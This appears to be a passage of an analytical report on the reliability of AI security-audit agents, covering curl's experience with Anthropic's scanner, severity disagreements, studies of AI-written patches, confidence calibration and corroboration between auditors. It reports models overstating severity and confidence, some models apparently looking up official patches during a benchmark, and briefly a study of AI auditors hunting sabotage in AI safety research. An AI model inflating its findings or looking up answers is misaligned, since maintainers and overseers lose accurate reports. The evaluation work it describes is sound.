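Five findings are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that curl differs from the average project. If 90.6% of findings were real everywhere, the chance that two or fewer of five would be real is under 1%. But Anthropic had reported flaws to 281 projects by late May, and if each had received five findings, about two would have had results this poor by chance. People heard about curl partly because the result was surprising. curl is also among the most heavily audited programs in the world, so its base rate of remaining flaws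 should be low.

*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester, calls the curl result real but not decisive, because Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks reported the opposite. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one Firefox release while testing Mythos, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of reports it rejected.

A larger test came in November, after curl joined Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. On 5 November the project received an automated email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, one rated medium and 44 low. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

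| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The last of these had the problem backwards, and its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

The scanner found something that needed fixing in 41 of 45 cases (91%), almost exactly the Glasswing rate, but the problem was a vulnerability in 11% of cases. A company could honestly advertise either percentage as its precision. Stenberg concludes that the reports are high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

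The 11% might have been higher but for two things. curl has been raising its bar for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have passed a year ago. Also, no finding in the email was rated above medium. In the earlier trial of the scanner on serious findings, only one of 97 was invalid. Precision on the most serious findings is evidently a poor guide to precision on the rest of the list. The scanner's 80% is still well above the roughly 43% of all reports to curl earlier in 2026 that turned out to be just bugs.

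Agents probably make this mistake because they lack the facts outside the code that determine whether an attacker can reach a bug. For instance, if a routine mishandles negative lengths, a maintainer may know that no caller ever passes one. Stenberg adds that AI tools tend to find problems no user has ever run into.

Agents are likely to make a similar error outside security, though what separates dangerous faults from other faults will differ. On a drug pump, a rounding fault may be dangerous only at certain doses of certain drugs. An agent that has not seen the manufacturer's hazard analysis would have to guess which ones, much as the scanner had to guess at curl's threat model. Nobody has measured how often it would guess wrong.

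### Severity

In May, reviewers moved 493 of the 1,587 real findings below "high". Counting only the real ones, then, the model's rating held for 69%.

Maintainers generally rated findings as less severe than Claude did. Among ledger entries with a severity rating from both sides, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% high or critical. These totals don't show exactly how many findings both sides rated high or critical, but that share must be between 42.8% (91.5 + 51.3 − 100) and 51.3% of the entries. Dividing each limit by 91.5% shows that maintainers agreed with somewhere between 47% and 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings.

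Anthropic attributes the disagreement over severity to rules that maintainers often have for their own projects, which Claude can't see when it rates a finding. Garrity suspects the cause is a generic instruction to the model, and notes that the ledger omits the component scores that would show where Claude and the maintainers disagree. Some maintainers may prefer to play down a flaw in their own software, but they know how people use it, and Anthropic's policy in *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* is generally to defer to them when they disagree.

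The comparison may understate the inflation. A maintainer's rating usually comes from a published security advisory, and a maintainer who decides that a finding is just a bug has no reason to publish one. Findings like the 36 from curl would then drop out of the comparison.

The November dashboard gives a much more flattering picture. It compares Claude's first rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings:

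| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly on 88% of the findings. Of the 1,430 findings that Claude rated high or critical, the firms kept 1,373 (96%) in that range, compared with 69% in May.

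Newer models may well be better at rating severity, but selection could produce the same jump in agreement without any improvement. The table includes only findings on the ledger, which are those Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic gives priority to serious ones. Suppose a model rates 1,000 real flaws high, and the firms agree about 600 and downgrade 400. If Anthropic puts all 600 on the ledger but only 25 of the downgraded ones, agreement on the ledger will be 96% (600 of 625). The firms also work for Anthropic, which does not say whether they see Claude's rating before choosing their own. If they do, some of the agreement may be deference.

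The table is more useful for showing the direction of the errors, although selection may affect that too. Claude's rating was higher than the firm's 169 times and lower 56 times. "Critical" was the least reliable of the serious labels. The firms agreed with it in only 56% of cases, and when they disagreed, they mostly chose "high".

### Whether the flaw is new

There are counts of findings that were not new, but no good rate. Garrity found 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck had noticed the same pattern in June and cited an OpenSSL flaw that another company, AISLE, had found and supplied a fix for well before Anthropic's report. In the scanner trial, 11 of the 97 findings were duplicates.

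The longer a finding waits to be reported, the more likely it is that someone else has already fixed the flaw. Anthropic had confirmed 6,009 findings by November but had sent maintainers only 1,862 that had been through this review, partly for lack of capacity. Meanwhile, other people are running similar tools on the same code. If they found and fixed 2% of the waiting flaws each month, about 11% would already be fixed after six months. A flaw that was new when an agent found it may not be new later, so a report should give the date on which someone last checked.

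### Whether the proposed fix works

In August 2026, 1Password started an argument about AI-written patches with *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026). For the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote patches for six serious flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and Chrome. Each official fix had changed several files, functions or code paths, and the flaws were less than two months old when the work began. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet said they used recent flaws because solutions to older ones end up in a model's training data, which inflates its measured success rate.

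The two models produced 6,480 patches under varied instructions, some of which deliberately included wrong information about the cause or the fix. The researchers dropped 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), a summary revised in October, gives the results for the remaining 6,080:

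| Outcome | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else of importance | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but changed other behaviour, such as rejecting valid input | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The clean-fix rate was 31% with carefully checked guidance and 15% with wrong guidance. An agent that misdiagnoses a real flaw is therefore likely to get the patch wrong too.

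The security firm Trail of Bits replied in a September post that called the benchmark misleading. Wheeler (2026) summarises its objections in *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation. Some prompts told the models to apply the wrong fix or not to test their work, and the models ran at default reasoning settings instead of the highest. Trail of Bits also found that 2,634 of 3,067 patches (86%) blocked the exploit the researchers supplied, though it acknowledged that blocking one exploit is not a full repair.

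Both sides have something at stake. Hussain (2026), who criticises the FLAWED paper in *FLAWED's Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research*, used to work at Trail of Bits and notes that all three of the paper's authors also came from Trail of Bits. The company was OpenAI's partner in Patch the Planet, a programme for fixing open-source software, and the FLAWED paper criticises two of its patches.

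The 86% and 26% figures differ mostly because they measure different things. One of the six flaws was in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, where text from a user could reach a component that executes it. Both models often responded by neutralising certain characters in the text. This stops the known exploit but leaves the dangerous component in place, and a differently worded input might still reach it. A proper fix replaces the component with a restricted one. 1Password found weaknesses of this kind in more than a third of the patches it counted as fixing the flaw.

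The 26% clean-fix rate is also uncertain because the same two models did the grading. Ottenheimer (2026) points out in *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* that the automatic grades matched the researchers' own review only 65.9% of the time. If the two disagree on 34.1% of all patches, the rate could be off by up to 34.1 percentage points, so human reviewers might have put it anywhere from 0% to 60%. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel and the researchers may have reviewed the harder cases.

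The grading errors that Ottenheimer describes in detail make the patches look too good, though he presents the errors as proof that the report is false. For the Linux flaw, 248 patches repeated a mistake that the kernel's maintainers had made in their first fix and corrected soon after. The graders caught 24 of them. In the Chrome case, many patches that moved the flaw elsewhere in the code passed as clean. The misleading prompts, however, make the models look worse than they would be with good information. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

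The kernel maintainers' mistake also shows that the study lacks a comparison with people. In the study of human security fixes cited earlier, about 7% of fixes failed to remove the flaw completely, but that study included flaws of every difficulty.

Other tests give higher figures on a broader range of flaws. *PatchBench* (2026) shows that a benchmark can easily overstate an agent's ability. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of the 300 tasks in an older benchmark, where a patch needed to stop only one known exploit and the official fixes were public. The researchers set 213 tasks of their own, countered memorisation, and checked that each patch removed the flaw and left the program working. The best agent solved 59% of these tasks, according to Wheeler. No agent solved any of the 67 hardest tasks. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026)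 reports that the best set-up correctly patched about 71% of 63 real crashes and the weakest 57%, compared with 52% for a 2025 agent on the same crashes.

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it is correct. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) had maintainers review code changes by agents from 2024 and 2025 that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to respond to comments. Stenberg's experience in November was similar. A few of the scanner's patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a person had to write the fix.

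A strong agent's patch is somewhat more likely than not to be right when the flaw is contained and there is a good test for it. The evidence supports less confidence when the flaw runs through several parts of a program. All these models have successors by now, and the only measured trend is upward, so these figures will soon be out of date.

### What would settle the rates

Random sampling would help most, and it needs less work than reviewers have already done. To estimate a rate near 90% to within three percentage points, a reviewer needs about

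1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 findings.

A random sample of roughly 400 of the 37,966 candidates would give a better estimate of the whole list's precision than 6,376 findings chosen for other reasons. The sample would have to be somewhat larger because findings from the same project tend to be right or wrong together. Curl's experience suggests that precision drops towards the bottom of the list, and a separate sample for each severity level would show whether it does. Reviewers would also have to record a verdict on every finding they drew, including the ones they could not reproduce.

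Reviewers should give their own rating before they see the report's, because a reviewer who sees "critical" at the top may start from that rating. Mixing in reports written by people, and some known to be false, would show whether reviewers treat AI findings differently and how often the reviewers are wrong. Patch reviews need a similar comparison. If 1Password's graders had also received unlabelled patches by experienced developers, readers would know whether 26% is poor for flaws this hard.

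Anthropic could publish the outcomes with small changes to its ledger. Each entry would need the maintainer's final verdict, with separate answers on whether the bug was real, whether it was a vulnerability, how severe it was and whether it was already known. Each withdrawal would need a reason. Because outcomes take time, it makes more sense to follow one month's reports until maintainers have dealt with them than to divide today's patches by today's reports. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed by 22 May would already make a useful group to follow this way.

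The pump manufacturer can do the same on a small scale. If it tests only the ten findings that look most convincing, it will get a good record for the agent but learn little about the other thirty. Also testing a few of those thirty, chosen at random, would give it a first estimate of the error rate for pump software. Until then, the 90.6% is a poor substitute because it comes from open-source code and from findings that reviewers had tried to reproduce. The pump finding's "critical" rating deserves even less weight because the agent has no information about which drugs the ward uses. The patch is short, but every dose would pass through the routine it changes, so a mistake could block legitimate doses on every pump that receives the update.

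## Whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its errors

Some audit tools give a confidence score with each finding, so the pump manufacturer may have a score to use before it has a track record for the tool. *Agent Audit* (2026), for example, describes a scanner that marks findings scoring 0.92 or more for immediate action and suppresses those below 0.30. The scanner reached 98.5% precision on examples built for the test, but that doesn't show whether about 92% of the findings scored 0.92 are real.

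Most research on agents' confidence concerns writing code and answering questions. On these tasks, models are usually overconfident, and many state barely more confidence in their correct work than in their incorrect work. Developers can correct overconfidence using past outcomes. It is much harder to fix confidence scores that rank findings poorly, and a reader with forty findings and one simulator needs the ranking to decide which findings to test first.

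### Where the number comes from

The easiest way to get a model's confidence is to ask for it, and researchers call the answer verbalized confidence. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, notes that this takes only one run and no access to the model's internals, so it works with commercial models that customers can reach only over the internet. However, the model may be giving much the same number out of habit. In the Wi-Fi fault tests reported in *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (2026), 71% of the stated confidences were exactly 0.95, on easy and hard cases alike.

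A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Averaging the probabilities of the tokens in a finding shows how predictable its wording was to the model. A false finding in stock phrases can therefore score higher than a true one about an unusual motor controller. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model's token probabilities may be well calibrated when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse.

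An auditor can also run the agent several times and use the share of runs that report a finding as its confidence. A finding reported in seven of ten runs would get 70%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and they reveal only mistakes that vary between runs. An agent that always overlooks a second dose check in the motor controller will wrongly report the pump flaw in every run, giving it 100% confidence.

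The remaining method is to train a separate predictor on past runs with known outcomes. The predictor can use anything in the record of a run, such as its length or a sudden drop in token probabilities, but someone first has to collect the outcomes.

All four methods usually produce a single number, which doesn't show the reason for any doubt. Matsnev's agents instead reported their confidence in their next action separately from whether the request left out something important. An auditor could use the same split to distinguish "I may have misread the retry routine" from "nobody has told me how the ward sets up its pumps".

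### How to score it

Suppose an agent reports ten findings, five at 90% confidence and five at 70%. Three of the findings at 90% are real, and one of those at 70% is.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the gap between confidence and reality. The scorer groups the findings by stated confidence, takes the difference in each group between the average confidence and the share that proved real, and averages the differences, weighted by group size:

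ECE = 5/10 × |0.90 − 0.60| + 5/10 × |0.70 − 0.20| = 0.40.

The Brier score, introduced earlier, averages the squared errors of the individual findings:

Brier = (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.37.

That is worse than the 0.25 the agent would have scored by writing 50% every time.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen real finding has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The four real and six false findings make 24 pairs. The real finding has higher confidence in 12 pairs, equal confidence in 10 and lower confidence in 2, so AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71.

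Now suppose someone replaces the agent's numbers, first with the share that proved real in each group and then with the overall share.

| Confidence on the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70%, as stated | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| 60% and 20% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 40% on everything | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

The confidence scores in the last row are perfectly calibrated but useless for triage, a problem that *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also describes. Readers therefore learn little from an ECE published without an AUROC. *Look Here, Then Decide* (2026), which studies small models that rank possible memory flaws, adds a more practical measure, the precision among the first 10, 25 or 40 candidates. An engineer with time to check five of the ten findings above would find three real ones by starting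 with those the agent was most confident about, compared with an average of two by picking at random.

### A test on a hundred programming tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed of these studies in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software, averaging 107 lines across about four files. Three models attempted the tasks. A second agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code but not run the tests.

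The researchers asked for estimates at several points. Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the code. During the work, it saw the attempt so far, and afterwards it saw the finished patch. In a variant of the final estimate, the researchers told the agent to look for bugs before giving a number.

| Model and actual success rate | When it gave the estimate | Average prediction | ECE | AUROC |
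|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, 35% | Before | 70% | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| | After | 73% | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 61% | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, 22% | Before | 99% | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | After | 77% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 62% | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 27% | Before | 64% | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| | After | 61% | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| | After, looking for bugs | 47% | 0.24 | 0.64 |

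Every average is far too high. The models' Brier scores were also worse than if each model had given its actual success rate as the estimate for every task. GPT-5.2-Codex would have scored 0.23 that way, but its estimates after the work scored 0.40. The three models could not correct one another either, because their forecasts before the work mostly agreed and were mostly wrong.

The AUROC column matters more for triage, and its values are close to 0.5, the level expected from chance. They are also imprecise because there are only 100 tasks. For the confidence GPT-5.2-Codex states after finishing a task, the 95% interval is 0.46 to 0.70, which is consistent with either no ability or a moderate ability to rank its successes above its failures.

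All three models were slightly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, even though they could see the patch by then. The differences could be chance, but Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, an agent initially gave itself a 45% chance of success because the task depended on an exact setting name that it had no way to look up. After reading a tidy patch, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed. A checking agent that reads a well-written account of the pump flaw could make the same mistake.

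The agents' estimates of their chance of success fell as they worked, but by about as much in attempts that succeeded as in those that failed. Three-quarters of the way through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 17%, below its actual success rate of 27%. It had gone from overconfident to underconfident, while its AUROC had dropped from 0.62 to 0.52.

Asking a reviewer to look for bugs helped in some cases. One patch that failed was supposed to make a library catalogue return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs noticed that a later routine would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave it a 25% chance.

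Over all 100 tasks, the gain from the bug-hunting prompt depended on the model. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 on patches that failed, so the agent became less confident but no better at telling the two apart. The drops were 8 and 16 points with Claude Opus 4.5, and 5 and 18 points with Gemini 3 Pro. Both of these models lost more confidence on the failed patches, as they should, but neither difference is large enough to rule out chance. The bug hunt also cost $0.52 per patch instead of $0.23.

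### What refitting can and cannot do

If an agent is always too confident, the obvious remedy is to correct its numbers using past results. The usual technique is Platt scaling, which fits a curve to pairs of stated confidence and outcome:

corrected probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × stated confidence + b)).

The fitting procedure chooses a and b so that the corrected numbers match the outcomes as closely as possible. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the estimates GPT-5.2-Codex gave after doing the work, ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. The 0.01 probably understates the error on new tasks. The success rate in a new set of a hundred tasks would vary by about five points either way, so an error that small suggests that the researchers fitted and scored the curve on the same tasks.

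Even a perfectly fitted curve would not change how the patches are ranked. As long as a is positive, a higher stated confidence always gives a higher corrected one, so AUROC stays at 0.58. The curve also flattens when the stated confidences carry little information. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, for example, a stated 90% becomes 37% and a stated 50% becomes 32%. The corrected confidences are calibrated, but they are all close to one third, roughly the share of this agent's patches that work.

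How much an AUROC of 0.58 is worth depends on how the scores are spread. Suppose 35% of findings are real, and the scores of the real and the false findings each follow a bell curve of the same width. An engineer who checks the top-ranked fifth of the list would then find:

| AUROC | Share real in the top fifth |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 35% |
| 0.58 | 44% |
| 0.71 | 61% |
| 0.85 | 81% |

The case for putting a probability on every finding depends on whether the agent is more confident in its correct findings than in its wrong ones. If it isn't, correcting its probabilities would give the pump manufacturer's 90%, 60% and 20% groups the same number, the agent's average accuracy. A record of the auditor's past findings, which the third proposal would print anyway, already provides that number, so a probability on each finding would add no information.

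Refitting can improve the ranking if it uses something besides the stated number. Suppose an agent gives every finding 80% confidence, but 90% of its memory-error findings are real and only 40% of its findings about business rules are. A separate correction for each type would rank the memory errors first. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a version of this on 14 models that repaired bugs, patched vulnerabilities and answered code-review comments. They grouped similar samples and fitted a curve to each group. This improved calibration over a single curve, mostly for review comments and less for the two kinds of repair. The best token-based score they tried was the lowest probability the model gave to any token in its answer, perhaps because one wrong token can ruin a patch.

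### Training on whole runs

A predictor that sees the whole run has more information to use. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) summarised each run in 48 measurements, largely of how token probabilities varied within and between steps, and trained a simple formula to predict success from them. On HLE, a set of very hard exam questions, ECE fell from 0.656 for verbalized confidence to 0.031, but AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Ranking improved more on two other question sets, where AUROC rose from 0.655 to 0.752 and from 0.593 to 0.706. A trained predictor can therefore add information, although on HLE nearly all of the gain was in calibration. This predictor also needs token probabilities, which many commercial providers withhold.

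Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained the agent itself, rewarding a small open model for stating confidence that matched the outcome of the whole task. In three simulated settings (household chores, text adventures and online shopping), AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. However, a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86. The trained confidence added some information beyond those two measures, mostly in the shopping task. Further tests on the live agent showed that the model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail and was much less able to tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. An auditing agent trained this way might learn that it does poorly on motor controllers without learning which of its motor-controller findings are wrong.

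*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey built around 120 papers, includes a similar comparison on four models. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared late in a run.

The survey also explains why an agent's confidence in each step is a poor guide to whether its conclusion is right. Suppose an agent reads ten routines to reach a finding and is right about each of them 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it reads all ten correctly in 35% of audits. If they always occur together, the figure is 90%, and if they never overlap, it is zero. The agent is perfectly calibrated on every step in all three cases, so someone has to score the finding itself.

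### Newer models

The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are several versions old. Later ones are still mostly overconfident, though some of them rank better.

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose open mathematical conjectures it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Of these, 87 turned out to be clearly stated and still open. The model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% on those 87 and solved nine (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for assigning every conjecture a 50% chance.

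Yet the agent's AUROC was 0.714. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it had given 50–59% confidence and 3 of the 8 it had given 80–89%. Its success rate was 24% on problems it had given 75% or above and 7% on the rest. With only nine successes, a standard approximation puts the 95% interval for the AUROC at roughly 0.52 to 0.91, so the agent can probably rank problems by its chance of solving them, but how well is very uncertain. If this ability is real, the stated confidence of such an agent is worth refitting.

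Other tests of recent models disagree about how bad the overconfidence is:

- In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its chances on command-line tasks before starting, by 13 to 41 percentage points.
- On the questions in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, except for mild overconfidence when the evidence was buried in other material.
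- In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated of eight models on questions involving images, but it still overstated its accuracy by 10 points. The worst model overstated its accuracy by nearly 60.

The direction of the error can also change between models. *AgentTime* (2026) had agents predict their own scores on a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their estimates had little relation to how they had done on each task. GPT-5.6 Sol also guessed too high, but Claude Opus 5 usually guessed too low, typically by more than 10 points. The two newer models gave their estimates in a separate exchange after the work, which may account for part of the change. A correction therefore applies only to the model version and way of asking it was measured on. A company that subtracted 20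 points from Opus 5's estimates because that had worked for Opus 4.8 would have put Opus 5 about 30 points too low.

### Tests closer to an audit

Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, asked three models whether code they had just written was secure. On 100 short Python tasks, with 36,000 samples in all, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the models' answers ranged from 0.25 to 0.46. Token probabilities were much worse calibrated, with an ECE of about 0.80. On 125 tasks that required patching known vulnerabilities in real projects, ECE was 0.70 to 0.73.

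Repeated runs appeared almost perfectly calibrated, but only because the researchers calculated confidence as the share of 20 samples that passed the security tests. The confidence was therefore based on the results it was supposed to predict, and an auditor who already had such tests would not need it.

The study probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence about security. On the short tasks, the researchers told the models to assume that the code worked, then counted broken code as insecure. A model could correctly judge that a program had no vulnerabilities and still lose marks because it crashed. Two of the models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

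Amazon had better results with narrower questions. *RuleForge* (Garg, Hager and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system for writing rules that spot malicious web requests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet estimates the chance that a rule will miss some attacks and the chance that it responds to something that merely accompanies the attack. On 100 rules, a score combining the two estimates had an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.17, judged mostly by whether the traffic each rule caught came from known bad addresses. Naming the ways a rule can fail may have helped, much as asking for bugs helped in some of the patch reviews. An auditor could likewise ask how likely it is that another routine checks the dose, instead of how confident the agent is in the pump finding overall.

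The test closest to real audit findings used verdicts instead of probabilities. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) tested 24 combinations of model and agent software on a production codebase whose flaws were not yet public. Each model then rechecked its own findings in a separate session. Of the 1,232 reports that the models explicitly rejected, later review judged 680 real, 541 false and 11 uncertain, so a rejected report was more likely to be real than not. Many of those 680 duplicated findings that the same model had kept. Counting each flaw once per run, the models kept 3,979 confirmed flaws and discarded 455, about 10% of the total. Rechecking was useful for shortening the list, but a model's rejection was not a good reason to call a particular finding false.

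*Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) studied a related kind of audit, in which nine AI models searched records of AI safety research for sabotage. It found that the models' confidence in a suggestion was only weakly related to whether the suggestion was right.

No published study appears to have compared an auditing agent's stated probabilities with what people later found out about the same flaws. The results on patches may not carry over, because a patch has to satisfy every requirement at once, while a finding needs only one path through the code on which something goes wrong. The base rates also differ. An agent that wrote 90% on everything would be badly overconfident about SWE-bench Pro patches, but almost perfectly calibrated on whether the reviewed Glasswing flaws existed. It would have been far too confident that curl's 45 findings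 were vulnerabilities, since only 11% were. Matching the base rate doesn't show that an agent can pick out the false findings, which is harder and which nobody has measured.

### What would settle it

Testing whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its errors requires logging its confidence in each finding and the reviewer's later decision, for thousands of findings per model version. By the sample-size formula used earlier for error rates, measuring the share of real findings at a stated confidence near 70% to within five points takes about 323 findings. An agent that uses five levels of confidence would need about 1,600. Measuring how well confidence ranks real findings above false ones takes a similar number. With 1,000 findings, half of them real, an AUROC near 0.6 has a margin of error of about ±0.035. If 900 of the 1,000 are real, the margin grows to about ±0.055, because there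 are only 100 false findings to compare with the real ones.

The agent has to state its confidence separately for each claim, before anyone checks the finding. Reviewers also need to check findings at every level of confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* describes using stated confidence only to sort answers into groups, then having people check a sample from each. This gives each group a measured error rate, whatever confidence the agent stated. Anyone who fits a correction to the stated confidence should test it on later findings and compare it with simple predictors such as the type of flaw and the length of the run.

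Anthropic had 6,376 reviewed findings by November. That is enough for such a study if its models stated their confidence at the time and enough of the findings came from one model version. Publishing each stated confidence next to the reviewer's verdict would let outsiders calculate all three scores.

The pump manufacturer could start with its own forty findings, recording the agent's confidence in each before using the simulator. If only five of the ten findings at 90% proved real, that would be strong evidence of overconfidence, because a calibrated agent would get five or fewer right less than 0.2% of the time. The forty findings might still not show whether the agent gives real findings higher confidence than false ones. If about half were real, an AUROC of 0.6 would have a margin of error of about 0.18 either way, too wide to distinguish it from the 0.5 expected by chance.

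## When agreement between auditors counts as corroboration

A manufacturer that can't rely on one agent's confidence scores might give the same code to a second agent and start with the findings both report. The Admiralty Code's top credibility rating, "Confirmed by other sources", reflects the same idea. The second report should count for less the more easily it could be wrong for the same reason as the first. Two AI auditors may share a model, a prompt or a misleading design document, and a reader who doesn't know what they share can't tell whether the second report confirms the first or repeats its mistake.

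### What a second report adds

Suppose 10% of the places an auditor examines contain a real flaw. The auditor reports 80% of the real flaws and raises a false alarm at 10% of the sound places, so a report is eight times as likely where there is a flaw as where there is none. Statisticians call this factor the likelihood ratio. The odds of a flaw start at 1 to 9, and one report multiplies them by 8:

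1/9 × 8 = 8/9, or a probability of about 47%.

A second, independent auditor with the same error rates multiplies the odds by 8 again:

8/9 × 8 = 64/9, or about 88%.

If the second auditor only repeats the first one's report, they will do so whether or not the flaw is real. The repeated report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability that the flaw is real stays at 47%.

Two good auditors can be independent and still agree often, because both find the real flaws. They are independent if an error by one doesn't make the same error by the other more likely, whether that error is a false alarm on sound code or a missed flaw.

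Most pairs of auditors are neither fully independent nor copies of each other. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for the cases in between. If two auditors each raise a false alarm with probability f, and ρ is the correlation between their false alarms, then

chance that both raise a false alarm = f² + ρ × f × (1 − f).

The same formula gives the chance that both report a real flaw. With the error rates in the example, and the same correlation for real flaws and false alarms, the results are:

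| Correlation | Both raise a false alarm at a sound place | Probability that a flaw both report is real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 59% |
| 1 (a copy) | 10.0% | 47% |

A correlation of 0.3 already removes half of what the second report would otherwise add.

### Rules for combining reports

Kantor and colleagues examined this problem in a 2017 report for the US Department of Homeland Security because they expected software to combine cyberattack warnings automatically. In their example, an algorithm attaches 80% confidence to a warning and reports its own past error rate of about 15%. The recipient can't tell whether the 80% already accounts for those errors. If it does, multiplying 80% by 85% to get 68% discounts the warning twice. Kantor and colleagues could not determine which way people interpret such figures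 in practice.

Two rules for combining reports can be compared using a scale that divides probability into five bands. When a highly reliable source chooses a band, that band gets a weight of 80% and the other 20% goes to its neighbours. One rule calculates the probability that at least one of the two reports is right about a band, which is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − p′) for weights p and p′. The other converts the weights to odds and multiplies them.

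| Rule | The two sources choose | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one is right | 0–20% and 40–60% | 80 | 28 | 80 | 10 |
| At least one is right | 40–60% both times | 0 | 19 | 96 | 19 |
| Multiply the odds | 0–20% and 40–60% | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Multiply the odds | 40–60% both times | 0 | 1 | 94 | 1 |

The first rule handles disagreement sensibly because each source's choice keeps its weight. It does worse when the sources agree, because combining them makes the result less clear. Each report alone favours the middle band over its neighbours by 8 to 1, but the combination favours it by only about 5 to 1.

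Multiplying the odds works well when sources agree but badly when they disagree. If two sources choose different bands and each gives the other's choice a weight of zero, the product is zero for both choices, and the only band left is one that neither source chose. Auditors can avoid this failure by never giving any possibility a probability of exactly zero.

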